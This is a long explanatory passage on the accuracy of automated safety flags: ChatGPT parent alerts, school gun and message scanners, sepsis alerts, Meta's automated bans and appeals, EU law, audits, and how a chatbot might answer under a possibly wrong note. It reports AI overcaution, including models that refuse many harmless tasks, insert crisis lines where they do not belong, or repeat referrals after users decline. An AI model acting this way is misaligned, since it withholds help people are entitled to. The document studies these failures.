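The Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Testers posing as teenagers sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a help line. The parents' accounts received two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

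These numbers don't imply a sensitivity of less than 1%, because several prompts can belong to the same conversation, and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each one. A message can also warrant a help line but not a call to a parent.

In a second, more worrying test, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. If the system caught even a quarter of such conversations, the chance of it missing 12 out of 12 would be only about 3%. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who works with the institute, describes a clear case for an alert, a message in which one tester wrote of needing a plan to "end it" and having to stick to it.

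OpenAI disputes the findings. It says that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because it first checks the parent's identity. It has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. The identity check is sensible, since an alert about a suicidal child could do serious harm if it went to a stranger or an abuser. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That may still fall within the "several hours" OpenAI describes, but Fowler reports failures well after that.

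The wider testing did produce four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* infers from this that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Relying on history would help limit false alarms, because a single dark joke wouldn't trigger an alert to a parent, but it would fail a teenager who mentions a plan for the first time on a new account. A better rule would require a history for vague remarks but not for an explicit plan. The test can't show whether the detector missed the conversations that produced no alert or reviewers dismissed them.

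The system can also fail before it checks any messages for signs of distress. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, including hints that they were younger, such as middle-school homework, and then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. For a parent to receive an alert, OpenAI has to know that the user is a teenager, a parent has to have linked the accounts, the detector has to flag the conversation, and a reviewer has to agree. Each check added to remove false alarms can also stop an alert about a real case. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently, parents would be alerted to only 41% of serious cases.

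ChatGPT's replies didn't fully make up for the missing alerts, and an alert adds more when the chatbot's own reply is weaker. When clinicians thought a prompt warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses before the teen version launched and in 23% afterwards. It did encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch.

The institute is partly funded by AI companies, including some whose products it tests, but its results are specific enough for OpenAI to check. They are little help in judging how often false alerts occur, because all 450 prompts were about dangerous subjects. A false alert could lead a teenager to stop confiding in anyone or expose them to a violent parent. Those risks are good reasons to have a person check an alert before it is sent, but they don't justify sending no alert when a child has described a plan.

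### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that scans school camera footage for guns mistook a student's crisp packet for one at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system came from the company Omnilert. The 16-year-old student was sitting outside the school after football practice and had put the empty packet in his pocket. Police officers arrived with their guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

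The school district's security department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal, who had also received the alert, didn't realise it had been cancelled. She contacted the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support.

The district therefore had a confirmatory test that gave the right answer, but it failed to protect the student because the alert had gone to several people at once and the cancellation didn't reach all of them in time. Omnilert said afterwards that the process had functioned as intended. That claim is defensible for the software, which the company designed to leave the decision to people, but not for the whole system, because officers still pointed guns at a child.

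If a student does have a gun, waiting two minutes for reviewers to check the alert could lead to deaths, so a school may want to alert the principal and the reviewers at the same time. It then needs a way to withdraw the alert just as quickly from everyone who received it, including officers already on their way.

### Software that reads students' messages

Many American schools also use software that scans what students write on school accounts. The Associated Press obtained figures for one such product, Gaggle, from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

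A precision of about one third is much better than the 12% in the running example. It is acceptable if a counsellor reads the message and moves on, but far too low if the alert leads directly to the police. In an online chat with classmates, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people, the news agency reported. The school's monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. State law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to find out what a child meant.

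The software also finds students in real danger. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric assessment. The count doesn't show whether a given hospitalisation saved a life or frightened a child who needed only a conversation.

### Why the response grows more severe

A detector can only flag text, but a reviewer can then close the writer's account, police can arrest the writer, and a court can keep them in custody. At each later stage, the decision-maker has more power over the writer and usually knows less about the original text.

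Each person who handles a case may also assume that someone earlier checked it. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to dangerous people. Careful reviewers report 45 of the 50 to the police, plus 50 others by mistake, so 47% of their reports are correct. Reviewers who mostly trust the detector report the same 45, plus 450 others by mistake, so 9% are correct. In both cases, the police hear that trained staff have reviewed the threat and found it credible.

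A report can seem better supported than it is when it passes through several organisations. The farmer's messages reached the state police through OpenAI, the FBI and the Brazilian justice ministry. All three relied on the same messages, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the FBI or the ministry had investigated the man themselves.

Fear of blame also encourages people to act on alerts. A principal who ignores an alert about a gun, or an officer who doesn't respond to one, could be responsible for deaths. If they act and the alert is false, they can say they followed procedure. Each decision may be reasonable for the person making it, even when the result is absurd. A report to the police should therefore include the user's words, the chatbot's replies, what the reviewer could and could not check, and how often similar reports have been right.

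## Second checks, human review and appeals

In the running example, the detector flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. Suppose a reviewer checks every flag before anyone acts on it, passing 90% of the correct flags and dismissing 95% of the mistaken ones. That leaves 1,215 correct flags and about 499 mistaken ones, which raises precision from 12% to 71%. Under the illustrative values used earlier, police visits do more good than harm only if precision is above 33%, so adding the second check would make them worthwhile.

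The reviewer also dismisses 135 people who do show signs of suicidal planning, in addition to the 150 the detector missed. That loss is acceptable when the action is severe. For the help-line message, with the same values, the check increases the net good by only about 5%, which hardly justifies having strangers read 11,335 people's conversations.

At five minutes per flag, human review in the example would also take about 24 full-time reviewers, and a service with a billion users would need about 24,000. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give the job to another AI model.

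### When both checks make the same mistake

The 71% figure holds only if the reviewer is as accurate on the detector's mistakes as on ordinary messages. But the wrongly flagged messages are the 1% of harmless ones that already misled the detector, and many of them would mislead the reviewer too.

| Second check | Right flags passed | Wrong flags passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
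| Dismisses 95% of wrong flags | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |
| Misled by a fifth of them, dismisses 95% of the rest | 1,215 | 2,396 | 34% |
| Dismisses only half | 1,215 | 4,993 | 20% |

A second check multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the share of correct flags it passes divided by the share of incorrect flags it passes. This ratio is 18 in the second row and 1.8 in the last. A second check therefore helps to the extent that its errors differ from the detector's, and even a modest overlap in errors removes much of the benefit.

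Using a second model from another supplier does not guarantee an independent check, because the two models may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave when both were wrong. On one set of benchmarks, a Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases, although they had no announced connection. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors.

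Those were multiple-choice questions, but a flag is a yes or a no, so two models that are both wrong about it always agree. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong about the same message. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some evidence on how much models' errors overlap. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

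A second check is more likely to catch mistakes if it uses different evidence, as a colonoscopy does after a stool test. If the detector read one message, the second model could read the whole conversation, or the chatbot could ask the user what they meant. A company can also test whether the two models make the same mistakes by collecting a few hundred of the detector's known mistakes and counting how many the second model repeats. That count is a much better guide to the pipeline's precision than the second model's score on a general test.

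### Reviewers who trust the flag

People make different mistakes from software only if they reach their own judgement. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

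The mammogram ratings weren't yes-or-no decisions, so they translate only loosely to flags. But if a reviewer in the running example dismissed 45.5% of the wrong flags, precision would be about 18%. With 19.8% dismissed, it would be 13%, barely better than with no review.

This tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias, although people also defer to other people. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If a reviewer can approve a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, the reviewer will approve more wrong flags.

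Other evidence is less bleak. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. Trained reviewers with enough time may do far better than the radiologists. However, a reviewer who has to clear hundreds of flags in a shift is in some ways more like the online workers.

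In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues attribute over-reliance on AI to neglect of the base rate. A reviewer who knows that the detector catches 90% of true cases may assume that a flag is 90% likely to be right, when the true figure is 12%. The researchers propose that reviewers first estimate the probability themselves, then see the AI's output, and then a calculation that combines the two. They hadn't yet tested the design, and they note that judging first can make people ignore good advice as well as bad.

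### Reviewers who stop listening

A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may learn to distrust them, and then dismiss the true ones too. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, studied this in 3,047 people who had a colonoscopy at a hospital in Seoul. Some examination rooms had one of two AI systems that drew a green box around anything that looked like a growth. On test videos, both systems found every growth, but one wrongly drew a box on 3.2% of frames and the other on 0.6%.

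| | No AI | 3.2% false positives | 0.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| Share in whom doctors found an adenoma | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Share of patients with removals whose growths were all unimportant | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

The system with fewer false alarms, 1.2 a minute, helped doctors find more adenomas. The other raised 3.3 a minute, gave no benefit and led to more needless removals, even though its specificity was high, at 96.5%. Most of its false boxes stayed on the screen for between a tenth of a second and a second, long enough to catch a doctor's eye.

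The hospital didn't assign patients at random, and the doctors knew when they had AI help, so other differences may explain part of the result. But a Montreal study, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, is consistent with it. The study analysed 1,700 procedures by their place in the doctor's working day. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones, which was close to the rate without AI, about 40% throughout the day.

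Alarm fatigue means that each false alarm makes the reviewer slightly worse at recognising the next true case. The break-even formula misses this harm if H covers only the person flagged. If fatigue cut the reviewer's sensitivity in the running example from 90% to 70%, the reviewer would dismiss 405 true cases instead of 135.

### Sepsis alerts

American hospitals have widely used automatic alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a prediction model released in 2018 by Epic, which makes patient-record software. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a precision of 12%.

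Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. With thresholds set so that each model caught 60% of sepsis cases, the original's precision was 7% to 14% and the revised model's was 13% to 26%. This is an improvement, but at least 74% of the patients the revised model flagged didn't have sepsis.

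To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could fail badly. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a specificity of 96% and a precision of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower specificity, 88%, but a higher precision, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

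The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the burden on staff is heavier than the precision per patient suggests. At another site, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

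Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside to help separate real cases from false alarms. They didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Appeals at Meta

An appeal is a second check that happens after the action and only if the affected person asks for it. It can undo a mistake, and it gives the company information about where its detector goes wrong. Both benefits depend on someone reviewing the case anew.

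In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. According to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and the goal for some types of violation was at least 90% by the end of the year.

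*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson and her husband for fraud in March. The couple ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. An automated appeal failed a week later, and Meta told Hanson that she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so the detector may have correctly flagged material that someone else posted. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times stepped in.

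*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, appealed her ban, Meta closed the case within minutes. She paid for a subscription with better support and got another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake, because the company hasn't explained which rule she allegedly broke.

Meta replies that its new models make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. Even if both claims are true, a lower overall error rate doesn't show that a model judges appeals well, because an appeal by someone wrongly banned concerns a case the first system got wrong. Suppose human reviewers uphold 20% of wrong bans. A model that makes fewer mistakes overall might still uphold 60% of them if it misreads the same posts as the model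 that issued the bans.

Making appeals too easy can also be risky, because the person who asks for a hacked account back may be the hacker. In May, hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A company needs to check who is appealing, but it can still have a person read the case.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, took its first case on an account ban in 2026. More than 750 people sent relevant comments, and many said they had been unable to appeal or had never received a reason for their ban. These people chose to write in, so their comments don't show how common wrongful bans are. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board called for detailed reasons, disclosure of any automation, a chance to explain an appeal in writing, and priority for human review in borderline cases.

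The Board nevertheless upheld the ban. The user had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta hadn't reviewed them promptly, acting only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board noted that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

A slow appeal can also come too late to help. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta later said its automated protections had suspended it by mistake. In Brazil, after a court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, the company listed among its measures human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on their campaigns' ad accounts. Wallace's description of the two cases suggests that fast human review is possible, at least for a handful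 of important accounts.

### A suspension that millions of people saw

On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, its coding app. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee promised to fix the problem, and Google restored the account within a day. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google blamed a false positive from its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and said the ban had nothing to do with AI use.

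A Google account can hold a person's email, photos and files, and can be used to reset passwords on other services. Another developer said that a frozen payment account had stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. It would help someone in that position if a flag on one service restricted only that service until a person had checked the flag. Google says this is already its standard approach to misuse of its AI products, and it is expanding verification by text message so that more people can recover an account themselves. Text verification is a sensible remedy when an account is flagged as hijacked, but not when it is flagged because a message was misread.

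### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Losing a business account could well count as a significant effect, but being refused an answer to a question almost certainly would not.

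A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a detector's flag might be an automated decision if reviewers nearly always follow it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed on their final position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied.

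Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires a hosting service that removes content or suspends an account to give the user specific reasons, including the facts and the rule it relied on. The service must also say whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms must offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means.

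Hanson lived in Portugal, so if software alone rejected her appeal, the rejection probably did not comply with Article 20. A platform might argue that staff supervise the system as a whole. The article also exempts small firms and covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so it may not help someone banned from a private chatbot.

### What appeal figures leave out

Suppose a company bans 10,000 people, 1,000 of them by mistake. If 400 of the 1,000 appeal and reviewers reinstate half of those, the company overturns 200 bans. It can report that it reversed only 2% of its decisions, although 10% were wrong.

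People who have done nothing wrong may not appeal because they don't know how, don't expect an answer or are ashamed of the accusation. The number of reversals also falls when appeals are reviewed less well. If a model that shares the detector's errors took over the reviews and reinstated only 50 people, the reported error rate would fall by three quarters, to 0.5%, even though the detector was no more accurate.

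The share of appeals that succeed can overstate the share of bans that were wrong, because people who were wrongly banned have more reason to appeal and some people who did break the rules also win. Appeals are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes a detector makes. For example, a sudden rise in successful appeals from novelists would be a good reason to check how the detector handles fiction.

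Companies can also make their error rates look lower by choosing a larger denominator. SmarterArticles quotes a Meta executive's estimate that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta has more recently reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people posted in a quarter. Both figures could describe the same system. If a platform removes 0.5% of all posts and 15% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.075% of posts.

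### When flags become training data

Companies improve detectors by training them on past cases. If a company treats every unreviewed flag in the running example as a true case and everyone else as safe, 88% of its examples of suicidal planning will be wrong. The novelist's chapters will be among them, and the 150 people the detector missed will be labeled safe. A test that uses the same labels can't reveal the problem, because a new detector that copied the old one's every decision would get a perfect score. Treating a ban as correct because nobody appealed has much the same effect.

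The sepsis study shows that this can happen even to careful researchers. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't rise after the revised model arrived, so the effect was probably small, although the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model. Patients whose sepsis was never treated didn't count as cases, so the measured sensitivity leaves out those whom both the model and the doctors missed.

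A company can avoid most of this by recording whether a person confirmed, dismissed or never reviewed each flag, and by training only on cases that someone judged without seeing the detector's decision.

### Random audits

The best source of such judgements is a random audit. The company randomly samples both flagged and unflagged cases, mixes them, and gives them to reviewers without revealing which were flagged, so the reviewers can't defer to the flag. The company can also measure the reviewers' accuracy by adding some cases with known answers.

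The flagged sample gives an estimate of precision, but missed cases are so rare that the unflagged sample may contain none. It takes less work to start looking for them among the flags that reviewers dismissed. With the independent reviewer, about one in 71 dismissed flags is a true case, so a sample of 700 would contain about ten.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold also helps. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged users with the highest scores include 100 of the 150 missed cases. A random sample of 2,000 of these users would contain about ten missed cases, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 100. The company should still sample users with low scores, because a detector that doesn't recognize a new slang term for suicide will give it a low score.

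A second detector can search far more conversations than people can, as the audit model did for Ash. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, the overlap between their results could be used to estimate how many cases both had missed. For example, if one detector finds 1,350 true cases, the other finds 1,200 and 1,080 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 1,350 × 1,200 ÷ 1,080 = 1,500. But if the true total is 1,500 and the detectors tend to find the same cases, sharing 1,190, the estimate falls to 1,361 and leaves out most of the cases both missed.

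Auditing unflagged conversations means reading the private messages of people who gave no cause for suspicion. Companies could ask for volunteers, but people with something to hide are less likely to agree. A better compromise is to remove names, keep the samples small and let auditors use the messages only for measurement, except in cases of immediate danger. In the running example, a yearly audit of 5,000 random users would intrude on fewer people than the detector wrongly flags in a week.

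## How a model should act when the flag may be wrong

A company can use audits to learn how often its flags are right, but the acting model still has to reply to each flagged user. Suppose a user drafts a short story with a chatbot, and the story's narrator plans to kill herself. A safety system misreads the draft and writes a note: "The user has expressed suicidal intent." The next day, the user opens a new conversation and asks how much paracetamol they can take for a headache. The acting model receives the question and the note, but not the story.

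A note like this is most useful when the current message gives no sign of danger, but that is also when the model is least able to detect that the note is wrong. A flag adds little when users say outright that they are suicidal. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, which recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time. Chatbots respond less reliably to indirect signs. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a prompt about teenage users cut chatbots' overall failure rate with simulated teenagers from 43.3% to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time.

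### Five possible replies

The chatbot could follow any of these policies:

- Obey the note. It declines to discuss medicines and gives the number of a crisis line.
- Ignore the note. It gives the dose, as it would to anyone, and treats any follow-up question the same way.
- Ask first. It asks whether the user is thinking of harming themselves, and gives the dose after they answer.
- Give a reply that suits both possibilities. It gives the dose on the packet, warns the user not to exceed it, and explains that anyone who has taken too much needs urgent medical help even if they feel well. It also offers to talk if anything besides the headache is wrong. It won't discuss what amount would be dangerous.
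- Defer to a person. It passes the conversation to a trained reviewer while the user waits.

The losses below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the average harm of ignoring a correct note. If p is the chance that the flag is right, the expected loss is p × (loss if right) + (1 − p) × (loss if wrong). In the running example, p is 12%, the flag's precision, and rises to 57% after the user gives a worrying answer to a question.

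| Policy | Loss if flag right | Loss if flag wrong | Expected loss at 12% | Expected loss at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 20 | 10 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| Ignore | 100 | 0 | 12.0 | 57.0 |
| Ask first | 15 | 4 | 5.3 | **10.3** |
| Suit both | 25 | 2 | **4.8** | 15.1 |
| Defer | 10 | 15 | 14.4 | 12.2 |

At 12%, the reply that suits both possibilities is best. At 57%, asking first is best. The model has already asked something by then, so this means asking a second, more direct question. The two policies are equally good when 25p + 2(1 − p) = 15p + 4(1 − p), which gives p = 1/6, or about 17%. By the same method, ignoring the note is best below 2.6%, and deferring to a person is best above 69%.

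Obeying the note is never best here, because asking first has a lower loss in both columns. Someone who thinks a refusal protects a suicidal person much better than the table assumes could lower the loss for obeying a correct note from 20 to 5. Obeying would then be best at 57% but not at 12%. The result at 12% depends more on the loss of 100 for ignoring a correct note. If the chatbot's ordinary replies were careful enough to bring that loss below about 40, ignoring the note would be best at 12%. A company can therefore reduce its dependence on flags by making the chatbot's normal behaviour safer.

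Some evidence suggests that obeying a wrong cue does harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes 274 cases in which models inserted crisis lines or emergency advice into controlled therapy exercises where they didn't belong. A Gemini model accounted for 139 of these and a Claude Sonnet model for two, so the mistake is avoidable. In Yildirim's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks when it knew nothing about the user, 38.1% after a short description, and 46.0% when that description mentioned a mental health condition.

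### When nobody knows the odds

A company with a new detector may have no idea how often its flags are right. It could then use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. The regret of a policy is its loss minus the loss of the best policy in the same situation, and the company would choose the policy whose largest regret across situations is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if flag right | Regret if flag wrong | Largest regret |
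|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignore | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Ask first | 5 | 4 | **5** |
| Suit both | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| Defer | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Under minimax regret, the model should ask first, which is never far from the best choice. But the rule would lead to the same policy even if only 1% of flags were right, when asking would have an expected loss of 4.1, compared with 1.0 for ignoring the note. A company should therefore use minimax regret only until reviewers have labelled a couple of hundred random flags.

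### Clarifying questions

Each question takes the user some time and effort, so *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) recommends asking only when the answer would meaningfully change the decision, as it would in the headache conversation. If the answer shifts the odds tenfold, as in the earlier example, about 19% of flagged users would give a worrying answer and 81% a reassuring one. A reassuring answer lowers the chance that the flag is right to about 1.3%, where ignoring the note is best. If the model follows the best policy after each answer, the average loss falls from 4.8 to about 3, not counting the user's time and effort.

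Asking how the user is doing is less of a burden if the chatbot doesn't withhold the dose information until the user answers. It can state the dose and the warning first and then ask, so someone with a headache can take the tablet and ignore the question.

Language models have tended to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models could usually recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer it, even the Claude models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less, perhaps because the extra text made the question look answerable. A safety note might have the same effect by seeming to settle what the user meant. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites research in which models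 more often failed to ask for needed clarification as conversations grew longer, and in which AI agents invented missing details instead of asking for them.

Newer models do better on the clarifying-question test by Sturgeon and colleagues, where 25 models averaged 24.2% but the four latest scored between 62% and 81%. Instructions also help. Telling models to clarify unclear requests raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4% in Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

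The chatbot also needs a plan for users who admit to suicidal thoughts but refuse a crisis line. Nepal and colleagues had their simulated user decline help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, although the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending it through all ten refusals. Ten identical referrals would infuriate a writer who had been flagged by mistake, and may not do much for anyone else. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it. That question would be useful whether or not the flag was right, because a suicidal person could name an obstacle and a wrongly flagged writer could explain the mistake.

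### Partial answers

Withholding only the dangerous part of an answer is appropriate whether the flag is right or wrong. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to do something similar. In the last stage of training, each reply to a safety-related request gets one score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the model's reward is the product of the two. A seriously unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, and a bare refusal gets little because it isn't very helpful. To score well on a risky question, the model has to find something useful that it can safely provide.

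Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The new model's mistakes were also less severe. These results are encouraging for pipelines with imperfect detectors, because a model that judges its own reply for safety depends less on guessing what the user intends.

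Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found similar results for suicidal messages. In *Risk and Refusal*, they gave eight models real social media posts about suicide and self-harm. They sometimes added labels describing the suicidal themes or self-harm in the post, and sometimes a response protocol written with clinicians. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the labels reduced refusals in the models that refused most often, but significantly increased the share of replies with at least one safety problem in four of the eight models. For GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 57%. Some replies included irrelevant support services or recommended more drastic steps than the post warranted. The protocol alone reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets, and most of the benefit came without any labels.

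A company could therefore give every chatbot good instructions for replying to people in distress, instead of adding those instructions only when a message is flagged. But Goel and colleagues used another language model to grade the replies, and they tested only messages that really concerned suicide or self-harm. They did not measure how often the protocol would lead a chatbot to treat a person with a headache as a patient in crisis.

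Users also seem to prefer partial answers to flat refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to imagine a harmless or harmful reason for a request and then rate a chatbot's reply. Partial answers had less than half the negative effect of flat refusals. However, these answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing, so people may have liked them partly because they didn't notice the omission. An honest partial answer might be less popular, but users would know to look elsewhere for the rest. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more open approach: the model still refuses, but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

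When a request has two harmless meanings, the chatbot can answer both. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible interpretations of a question with an answer for each, which avoids a round of clarifying questions. In the headache conversation, a reply that began "If you are planning suicide" would be tactless. The chatbot can instead cover that possibility by warning about the dose and offering to talk.

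### Abstaining and deferring

Researchers have long studied when a classifier should decline to decide. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. The classifier abstains when the probability of its best guess is at most 1 − c. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses the same condition.

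Suppose abstaining carries a penalty of 0.2, so that the classifier abstains when its confidence is 80% or below. In the headache conversation, the note has an 88% probability of being wrong. The rule would dismiss the note because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the penalty is 10 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, dismissing the note has an expected penalty of 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, and accepting it has an expected penalty of 0.88. Abstaining, at 0.2, is then much better than either.

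A chatbot can answer a question without judging the user. For example, if a user who may or may not be suicidal asks about a dose, a reply that suits both possibilities gives the dose without deciding which is true.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the available information fits more than one answer, and more training data may not help. Asking the user a question can help, because the answer may add new information. In novelty rejection, the case, such as a message in new slang, is unlike anything in the training data. Consulting someone who knows the slang may then be more useful than asking the user another question.

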